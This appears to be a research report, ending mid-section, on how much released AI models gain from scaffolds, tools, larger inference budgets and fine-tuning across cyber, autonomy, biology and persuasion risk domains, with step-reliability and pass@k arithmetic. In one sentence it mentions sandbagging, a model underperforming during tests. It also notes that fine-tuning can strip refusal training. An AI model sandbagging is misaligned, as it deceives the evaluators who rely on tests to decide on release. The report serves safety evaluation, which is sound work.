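# How much AI models gain after release from scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning, compared across risk domains

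## What can change in an AI model's abilities after release

A post-release gain is an increase in what people can get a released AI model to do by adding to it or altering it, without the developer training a successor. For example, in March a company might test a model's ability to break into computer networks, find nothing alarming and put it on sale. By September, customers could be running the same model file inside better software and letting it work for longer, and it could get into practice networks that it failed to enter in March.

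This is a problem for anyone who relies on the March test, because a test measures a model on one day, with one setup. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on such tests. They also need to know which risk domains (areas where AI ability could cause severe harm, such as cyber operations, autonomous work, biology and persuasion) see the largest changes afterwards, because a safety margin that is generous for one domain might be far too small for another.

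### One model and one task

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. A large model has billions of them or more. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one.

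Suppose someone gives such a model a security exercise in which the solver must find a weakness in a practice web server, break in and copy a secret string from a file. The user's first prompt, or input to the model, is "Find the secret string on this server." The model has no connection to the server, so it can only write general advice. A better prompt, which names the server's software and asks for a ranked list of likely weaknesses, improves the advice, but the model still cannot retrieve the string.

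Next the user adds a tool, in this case a command line. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program runs it and returns the result to the model as text. One command is seldom enough to get into a server, so the user also adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so that it can act as an agent. The scaffold passes each result to the model, prompts it for the next step, stores notes on what has failed and repeats the process. The agent can then try the login page, read the error message and try something else.

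How long the agent may keep trying depends on its inference budget. Inference means running a model after training, and the inference budget is the computation the model may use on one task, usually counted in tokens. A small budget can end the run while the agent is still looking through the server's folders. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two ways to use a larger budget. The agent can make one long attempt, with room to explore and fix its mistakes, or several shorter attempts in parallel, any of which might succeed.

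Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It trains an existing model further on a small, targeted set of data or tasks, here perhaps a few thousand solved security exercises. Only the copy being trained changes, and it keeps the change in every later task. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies adaptation techniques partly by what changes and how long the change lasts. It groups prompting with retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's context, because both alter only that context.

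The terms in this field are easy to confuse. AI companies use "post-training" for a stage before release in which they turn a raw model into a usable product. The research group Epoch AI uses "post-training enhancements" for anything that improves a model after its first and most expensive round of training. Its 2023 study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covers five groups of enhancements: tools, prompting, scaffolding, better data for fine-tuning, and "solution choice", or generating several candidate answers and picking one. A developer can build any of these into a model or product before release. Only improvements added after release count as post-release gains, so a figure that covers all enhancements may overstate those gains.

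### Four sources of gain

When a released model turns out to be more capable than it appeared in testing, there are four possible explanations, which people often confuse with one another.

A model that seems to gain an ability after release may have had it all along. A latent capability is one that existed at release but that testing did not bring out, and elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation can fall short because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a run that stopped too early. AISI caps its standard cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do. If a model's score is still climbing when the budget runs out, AISI treats that score as a lower bound. A model that refuses a dangerous request also scores nothing on it, whatever its ability.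 Bengio and colleagues add the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test. Missed abilities matter because arguments for a model's safety often rest on the premise that an ability not seen in testing is unlikely to cause harm, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out.

A model can also improve after release because someone invents a new method. A better scaffold, or a better way of choosing among answers, improves every model that can use it at once. AI models can develop these methods too. In the experiments in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models build scaffolds for weaker ones. Gains from new methods are hard to separate from latent capability, because a new scaffold also works with whatever the weights already contain. A rough test is whether a diligent tester could have got the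 same result on release day with the methods then known. If so, better testing at release would reveal the gain. Otherwise, the tester can only allow for unexpected gains or test again later.

Developers have tried both to test models with current enhancements and to allow for future ones. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has testers prepare the model with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use, and makes some allowance for further enhancements from automated AI research. In a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to become dangerous "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The answer depends heavily on which advances count as surprising. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound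 risk?* recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance, on the grounds that no developer can imitate the whole machine learning research community.

Falling prices can also make more of a model's abilities available, without any new idea. Few people will try a run a hundred times if it costs thousands of dollars in tokens, but many could at a hundredth of the price. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, larger token budgets become affordable, which puts the abilities that depend on them within reach. However, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* reports that makers of closed models tend not to change the price of their older models, so a buyer who wants cheaper tokens usually has to switch to a newer model or an open one. Switching may well increase the danger, but it does not make the model originally tested more capable.

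Fine-tuning is the only one of the four that alters the weights. It can teach the model knowledge or habits it lacked, and it can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Both raise the score on a test of dangerous ability, but only teaching adds to what the model knows. An experiment that compares a fine-tuned copy with a model that still refuses will therefore measure both effects together.

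### Who can use which

What can change after a model's release depends largely on whether its weights are public. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights.

| Source of gain | What changes | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | The effort put into elicitation | Available, within the provider's rules and safeguards | Available |
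| New methods | Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Available, unless the method needs the weights | Available |
| Falling prices | The budget that users can afford | Available only if the provider cuts its price | Available as hardware and software get cheaper |
| Fine-tuning | The weights of a copy | Available only where the provider sells it | Available without anyone's permission |

Access to fine-tuning for closed models has been narrowing. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Some closed-model fine-tuning remains available elsewhere. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's company blog, announces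 an extension for existing customers of those two older OpenAI models.

Closed models also have an end date. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 for outside developers on December 11, 2026, which gives users about sixteen months to find ways of getting more out of it. Open weights have no such limit. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them once people have made copies, and that fine-tuning can remove their safeguards where nobody is monitoring. A closed model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives stolen weights as a particular reason to add a safety margin to test results, along with improvements that a developer may make before its next round of testing.

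### How testers measure the four domains

The standard test in cyber operations is the capture-the-flag exercise, a contained hacking problem in which the agent must find a hidden string, the "flag". A program can instantly check whether the agent has found it, and results are reported as the share of exercises solved. AISI also timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest, so it can express results in terms of how long the tasks take a human expert. Larger exercises called cyber ranges imitate a whole network and require an agent to complete a long chain of steps.

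Tests of autonomous work use long software tasks, such as fixing a program, training a small model or setting up a server. The usual measure is the time horizon. Unless another success rate is stated, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its cyber tasks, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model. Ordinary programming tasks are a proxy for the abilities that cause concern. The autonomy skills AISI tests include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers.

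Biology is harder to test directly, because a realistic test of weapons work would itself be dangerous. Evaluators instead ask the model expert-level questions, have it write or correct laboratory protocols, and compare its answers with those of people with doctorates in the field. Uplift studies, which are more expensive, compare a group of people who attempt a task with the model to a group who attempt it with, for example, only the internet.

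Researchers measure a model's persuasiveness by how much it changes people's opinions. Survey participants rate how much they agree with a statement, read a message from the model or talk with it, and rate the statement again. The researchers then compare the change with that in a control group and report the difference in points on the rating scale.

The four domains use at least four units, with no fixed way to convert between them. The size of a gain also depends on how the test's makers spread the difficulty. If a new scaffold lets an agent finish tasks twice as long as before, its success rate might rise by two points on a set of mostly short tasks it could already solve, but by thirty on a set where most tasks lie just beyond its old limit. On a biology quiz with four options per question, guessing alone would score 25% and further improvement can't register near 100%, whereas a time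 horizon has no upper limit. On an attitude scale, a shift of three points may look trivial but still be close to the most that any argument achieves, because people's willingness to change their minds sets the limit.

Epoch AI proposed measuring enhancements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have given the same improvement. The unit is useful when results on the same benchmark exist for models of many sizes, but much less so when the outcome is a change in human opinion. Even within one domain, the measured gain depends on the benchmark.

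### Thresholds, warning and the hypothesis

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or rule requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. Most frameworks that set these thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber operations and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added harmful manipulation in 2025. The wording of thresholds is still changing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Some frameworks also set a lower alert threshold to give early warning.

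The warning interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a dangerous ability and the point at which that ability can do severe harm. Governments and companies need this time to patch software, screen orders for dangerous genetic material or hold back the next model. Plans that rely on it assume that milder forms of an ability will appear, and that evaluators will notice them, before the dangerous form does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* identifies this as another common premise of safety arguments. Gains after release shorten the interval, because a model that was safely below a threshold on release day can cross it with no new release to prompt another test.

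The hypothesis here is that AI models gain the most after release in cyber operations and autonomous work, chiefly because an agent that writes code or attacks a server can see whether it has succeeded and try again. AISI makes a similar suggestion, that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. But AISI lists this as an open question and addresses only computing budgets. The evidence on the wider hypothesis is mixed, and the domain that gains most from a bigger budget may not be the one that gains most from a new scaffold or from fine-tuning.

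## Why some risk domains should gain more than others

In theory, post-release gains should be larger in cyber operations and autonomous work than in biology and persuasion, for four reasons. Small improvements in reliability compound over long tasks. Repeated attempts are more worthwhile when success is easy to recognise. An agent can restart many computer tasks after a failure. And in biology and persuasion, factors outside the model, such as laboratory skill or a listener's stubbornness, limit what a better model can achieve. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of each effect and shows how much it depends on the assumptions.

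### Long chains of steps

Suppose an agent must complete 32 steps to break into a network, and it gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the attempt, the agent's chance of success is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If a better scaffold raises its reliability to 99% per step, its chance of success rises to about 72%. On a task with only two steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 90% to 98%.

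In general, an agent with reliability p per step completes N steps with probability p^N. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest task, H steps, that a model can complete with success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 13 or 14 steps. With 99% reliability per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9%, about 693. Once reliability is high, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

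Higher reliability per step raises test scores most on tasks of medium length. On a 500-step task, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% still leaves the chance of completing the whole task below 1%, so a tester who records only complete successes would see almost no improvement. With that caveat, network attacks and long software projects should gain more than biology quiz questions and short conversations, which involve few steps.

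It assumes that reliability is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, but neither holds for real agents.

Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If an agent with 95% reliability notices and repairs four out of five mistakes before moving on, only 1% of its steps leave lasting damage, and its success over 32 steps is again about 72%. A scaffold that runs a test after every change might achieve this without making the model better at any single step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative rather than measured numbers to work through a case in which errors persist before they do harm. At each step, a run with no error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good.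 Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error, about 60% survive.

Agents can be poor at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to assess runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. The agent recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it does suggest that agents could find such evidence if a scaffold forced them to check. Rolling back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the restored agent would often have followed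 the same faulty plan again.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much a scaffold can help with long tasks. Its system splits a task into the smallest possible steps, gives agents one step at a time and catches errors as they arise. Few network attacks can be divided this neatly in advance.

One mistake also makes later mistakes more likely, so long tasks are harder than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, supplied all the numbers and instructions, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were largely unaffected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 10 models and 23,392 runs, reports that Qwen3 30B completed about 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% expected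 if steps failed independently.

Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted METR's results on software tasks reasonably well. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't establish whether the risk rises or falls. If some tasks are harder than others, the pooled curve can suggest a falling risk even when the risk within every task is constant or rising. In four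 experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The jump from 19% to 72% therefore illustrates why long tasks could be unusually sensitive to small improvements, but we can't use it to predict how much a particular scaffold will add.

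### Verifiers and retries

A verifier is any reliable way for an agent to check whether an attempt has succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and makes 20 independent ones. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an agent that can recognise success has a success rate of about 64%, while one that has to submit a single answer and picks blindly among the 20 stays at 5%.

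The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p in advance, so they run n attempts, count the c successes and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, for instance, pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. Testers then average pass@k over all tasks in the benchmark.

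That average usually rises more slowly than the single-task formula predicts. If an agent averages 5% because it succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, 20 attempts at each task raise the average to about 44%. Applying the formula to the 5% average would give 64%, but the agent's average can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in real benchmarks, where individual problems followed the formula but the hardest ones slowed the rise in the average.

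*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that the gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on recognising a correct answer. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model attempt mathematics problems many times. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the researchers chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to pick out the correct answers.

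A verifier that makes mistakes limits the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose an agent is right 5% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers will be correct, however long the agent keeps trying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such limits in programming benchmarks, where incorrect code often passed a short set of tests and failed a longer one. Weaker models produced more of these false successes. When the researchers penalized false successes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the amount of computation used. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between weaker models and false successes on three programming benchmarks.

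Success looks unusually easy to check in cyber operations. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, because it yields unauthorised access or information. Attackers also have a financial reason to pay for many attempts. Software projects have tests, which are useful but fallible. A plan for a biology experiment has no comparable check until someone carries it out. In persuasion, a listener who expresses agreement may only be being polite.

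The argument is weaker for cyber goals other than breaking into a system. An agent trying to stay hidden in a company's network for a month gets no immediate signal that it has succeeded, unlike an agent that finds the secret string in a practice exercise.

### Resettable tasks and one-attempt tasks

A verifier is much less useful to an agent that gets only one try. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish between tasks that an attacker can restart from the same point and tasks in which earlier actions change what happens next. An agent looking for a flaw in a program on its own computer can load a fresh copy after every failure, but an agent guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account, and a failed attack on a database may lead the site to block the agent's address. In their formal description of an agent, Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one for tasks of this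 second kind.

Many real attacks fall between these extremes, and detection can quickly reduce the advantage of retries. If the agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts also faces a 20% chance after each failure that defenders notice and shut it out, its chance of ever getting in is about 21%, even with unlimited compute. With no defenders, the same agent would have a chance of about 64% of getting in within 20 attempts, and would eventually succeed if it kept trying.

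Attackers have ways round this. Wei and colleagues describe one who studies a target, builds a copy and uses it to improve the agent before the real attack. The attacker can reset the copy after each practice run, so scaffolding and fine-tuning could still help where repeated attempts on the real target would not. An attacker who doesn't care which of a thousand similar companies to rob can also treat each one as a new attempt, at least until the defenders start sharing information.

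Within autonomous work, retries should also add more in self-contained software tasks than in, say, running a business. An agent can edit a copy of a program, run the tests and discard the copy, but it can't unsend an email or cancel a payment that has cleared. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that simply tried again after losing a confirmation message repeated an outside action in 53% of trials. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents still struggled in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information.

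### Bottlenecks outside the model

A better model improves only the part of a task that the model does. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and competent laboratory work, and manages the laboratory work 10% of the time. Raising the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 95% raises overall success from 5% to 9.5%. That nearly doubles the success rate, which could matter if many people tried, but a 45-point gain in planning adds only 4.5 points to overall success.

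Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. During preparations for their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Materials are another obstacle. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, then do the work by hand. Those with access to AI models completed the core tasks about as rarely as those with only the internet.

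Biology has a verifier, since cells grow or die, but it is slow, and using more tokens doesn't make cells grow faster. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt who can make one attempt a week would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight weeks. A software agent might make 20 attempts in an afternoon.

Researchers disagree about how long these barriers will last. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks, but also cite an analysis arguing that the barrier of hands-on knowledge is overstated. They describe experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists other systems that automate experimental design or guide laboratory work through smart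 glasses, but notes that none demonstrates making a weapon from start to finish. If robots take over more of the work, biology will become more like the long, machine-run tasks in which scaffolds should help most. METR (2026) warns that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful in biology, so a trial held soon after release could miss these gains.

The main limit on persuasion is the listener's willingness to change their mind. The listener also remembers a failed attempt and may be warier the next time. A campaign can try different messages on different people and keep the best, but it will still meet the same resistance.

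### Reasons the ranking could be wrong

The features that make a task easy to improve after release also make it easy to improve before release. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easiest to train on tasks that have an agreed right answer and where many attempts can be checked at once, quickly and accurately. It also helps if the check can rank answers by quality. Programming and practice hacking meet most of these conditions, so developers have good reason to train heavily on them and may leave little for users to add. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that models excel at what the laboratories chose to train, and that outsiders can profit from fine-tuning in checkable areas the laboratories neglected.

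Models are now trained to do some of what once required a scaffold. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not execute even four steps in a single turn when it did not write out its reasoning, while R1, a version trained to reason, executed over 100. A scaffold that made the model reason step by step would have improved V3 greatly but would add little to R1.

Whether this closes the gap depends on task length. Raising an agent's reliability from 99.5% to 99.9% per step increases its success rate on a 32-step task from about 85% to 97%, a much smaller gain than in the earlier example. On a 320-step task, the same improvement increases the success rate from about 20% to 73%. Heavy training may therefore move the large gains to longer tasks rather than eliminate them, and a benchmark built for older models would not contain tasks that long.

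Biology could also gain more from tools than the argument about long chains implies. That argument concerns occasional slips, but a model that lacks a fact will fail every time, even on a one-step question, and a single web search can supply the fact. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models helped novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. The study compared people with and without a model, so it doesn't measure gains after release, but it does show that the need for hands-on skill is no obstacle in the digital part of the work.

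Fine-tuning may add even more where a developer deliberately left knowledge out. Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such viruses, and it gained a modest ability in that area. Fine-tuning can also get answers from general-purpose models that refuse biology questions, although it may only reveal what those models already knew.

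Persuasion has a usable training signal even though it lacks a verifier during the conversation. Studies such as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measure how far people's attitudes move, and a developer can train a model to favour the replies that move them most. The signal is noisy and requires many participants, but it gives degrees of success, whereas a hacking exercise gives only pass or fail.

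### Predictions by domain and method

Together, these arguments predict a different ranking of domains for each method. Cyber operations should gain most from a larger inference budget, and equal gains in biology or persuasion would be evidence against the verifier argument. Scaffolds should help most on long tasks, but less with models that developers have already trained to work as agents. Fine-tuning may produce larger gains in biology than in cyber operations, because developers have left more for it to add in biology. In the table, "large" and "small" compare domains within a column, since gains in different domains have no common unit.

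| Domain | Tools | Scaffold | Inference budget | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Large: the model needs a command line to act at all | Large on long attacks; smaller for models already trained as agents | Large on resettable tasks; small against live, defended systems | Moderate: success is easy to check, but developers already train heavily on code |
| Autonomous work | Large: the model needs access to files and programs | Large on long tasks; smaller for models already trained as agents | Moderate to large where good tests exist; small in messy settings | Small to moderate, for the same reason as in cyber operations |
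| Biology | Large for missing facts; small for hands-on work | Moderate for design and planning; small in the laboratory without robots | Small: checking a result takes days and materials | Large where the developer withheld knowledge or trained the model to refuse; small for hands-on work |
| Persuasion | Small: facts help, but the listener sets the limit | Small: conversations are short | Small: the agent cannot test a reply on the same person and start again | Moderate: recorded attitude change provides a training signal |

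## Estimates compiled from published benchmark results

These predictions would be easier to test if every gain were measured in the same unit. Tom Davidson and three co-authors designed the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose in the December 2023 study by Epoch AI and its partners. They took scores from papers that had introduced enhancements rather than running their own experiments.

### How the calculation works

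The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, one of the models in the study, has 6.7 billion weights and was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and had none of these tools, took about 3.1 × 10^23, or roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so Epoch AI puts its gain on those benchmarks at more than 20.

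The figure is only a lower bound because no model in the comparison matched Toolformer. GPT-3 scored lower, so matching Toolformer would take more computation than GPT-3 used, but the published scores don't show how much more. Many figures in the study are lower bounds, and they depend on which models each paper included. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times its computation, which gives a lower bound of 7. This bound doesn't prove that tools helped less with question answering than with mathematics. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool.

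The comparison with GPT-3 is also imperfect because Toolformer comes from a different model family, so some of the difference may be due to architecture or training data. Only two of the study's 13 estimates have this problem.

Where no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a curve to the available scores. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and used perhaps ten times the training computation. A scaffold called LATS, which searches through many possible sequences of actions, scored 39 points higher than a simpler scaffold. If every 15 points requires ten times the training computation, the gain from LATS is equivalent to increasing that computation by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the curve is based on only two data points, and Epoch AI considers the result very uncertain.

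### Gains and costs by type

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
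| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks; about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A trained scoring model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on two mathematics benchmarks; about 5 on two easier ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

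The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training cost, and the highest in the study was 10%, for cleaned scientific papers. Inference usually cost no more than before, although a few methods multiplied its cost by about 100 or more. Far more people can therefore afford an enhancement than can afford to train a leading model.

The same method can produce very different gains on different tasks. OpenAI used instruction tuning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, first fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations and then training it to produce answers that people rated highly. The gain was over 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers and over 130 on three benchmarks of truthfulness and summarisation, but there was no gain on many other language benchmarks. As Epoch AI acknowledges, the largest figure overstates the gain, because the training optimised directly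 for people's preferences.

The estimates also depend on which models are used. The study first put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, at over 9 on many benchmarks. That estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. Extra computation therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made the gain from prompting look larger. A second estimate, from other models and mostly less mathematical tasks, gave gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the estimated gain was 0.05, which would mean that the prompt did serious harm. The calculation failed because, without the prompt, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

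More recent models also differ in how much they gain from the same method. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, excluding runs affected by a software fault, but only 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

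### What the figures imply for risk domains

The study's figures come from mathematics, coding, question answering and other language tasks. It includes no benchmarks of cyber operations, biology or persuasion. Coding tasks represent part of autonomous work fairly well, but factual questions are a poor proxy for biology.

Even with these proxies, the figures don't show whether coding or question answering gained more. The coding figures run from about 6, for a set of techniques applied to the programming model AlphaCode, to over 100, for giving AlphaCode a thousand times as many attempts. The question-answering figures run from below 2, in the second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, to about 400, in the very uncertain estimate for LATS. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, and many of the figures are only lower bounds.

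In one experiment in the survey that bears on the verifier argument, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when nobody checked the solutions, and to 38.2% when a program had tested them first. This supports the idea that progress is faster where success is easy to check, although here the check improved the fine-tuning data and did not involve retries.

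The unit often has no meaning for agents. The third step is to estimate how much training a model would need to do as well without the enhancement, but a model with no command line can't break into a server however large it is, so there is no C′ to estimate. Epoch AI gives this as the reason for leaving out many scaffolds, and it had too little data for an estimate on two of the three scaffolding entries in its main table. It described the cases closest to the risk domains without estimating a gain. In one, an agent planned chemical syntheses and ran them on robotic equipment. In another, agents tested on self-replication skills found a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The unit therefore can't measure the tool and scaffold gains that theory predicts will be largest.

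This unit can also exaggerate gains in domains where extra training achieves little. Suppose ten times more training computation adds 30 points to a model's score on a hacking benchmark but moves listeners' opinions by only half a point. A scaffold that adds 30 points in hacking has a gain of 10. A prompt that moves opinions by one point, which is a very small change, has a gain of 100 if the trend continues. Ranking domains by this unit would put persuasion far ahead of cyber operations.

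"Training computation" has also become harder to define. Developers now use much of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeded. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The same improvement could therefore have two quite different compute-equivalent gains, depending on which kind of training would be scaled up to match it.

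The gain can also change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of training computation rather than a single number. In its comparison of a modern model design with an older one, the gain rose from 6.3 to 26 as computation increased thirtyfold. Those experiments concerned initial training, but they are a reason not to apply figures from 2023 models to much larger ones.

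*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a possible replacement, a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how ability depends on training computation. This method would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need benchmark scores, and most persuasion experiments and laboratory trials don't produce scores that could be linked to the others.

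### A forecast of combined gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a trend from such figures in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model would become as people kept adding enhancements to it. They counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and at most 100 times as much as the usual inference.

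They first adjusted each published gain to a hypothetical "average task". A web browser, for instance, might have a gain of 20 on question answering but help less on other tasks, so they multiplied the gain by two-fifths and entered 8. They then allowed for overlap between methods of the same type by guessing how well each new method would combine with earlier ones and using that guess as an exponent on its adjusted gain. Toolformer had an adjusted gain of 7 and overlapped with existing tools, so they gave it an exponent of 0.3. This raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

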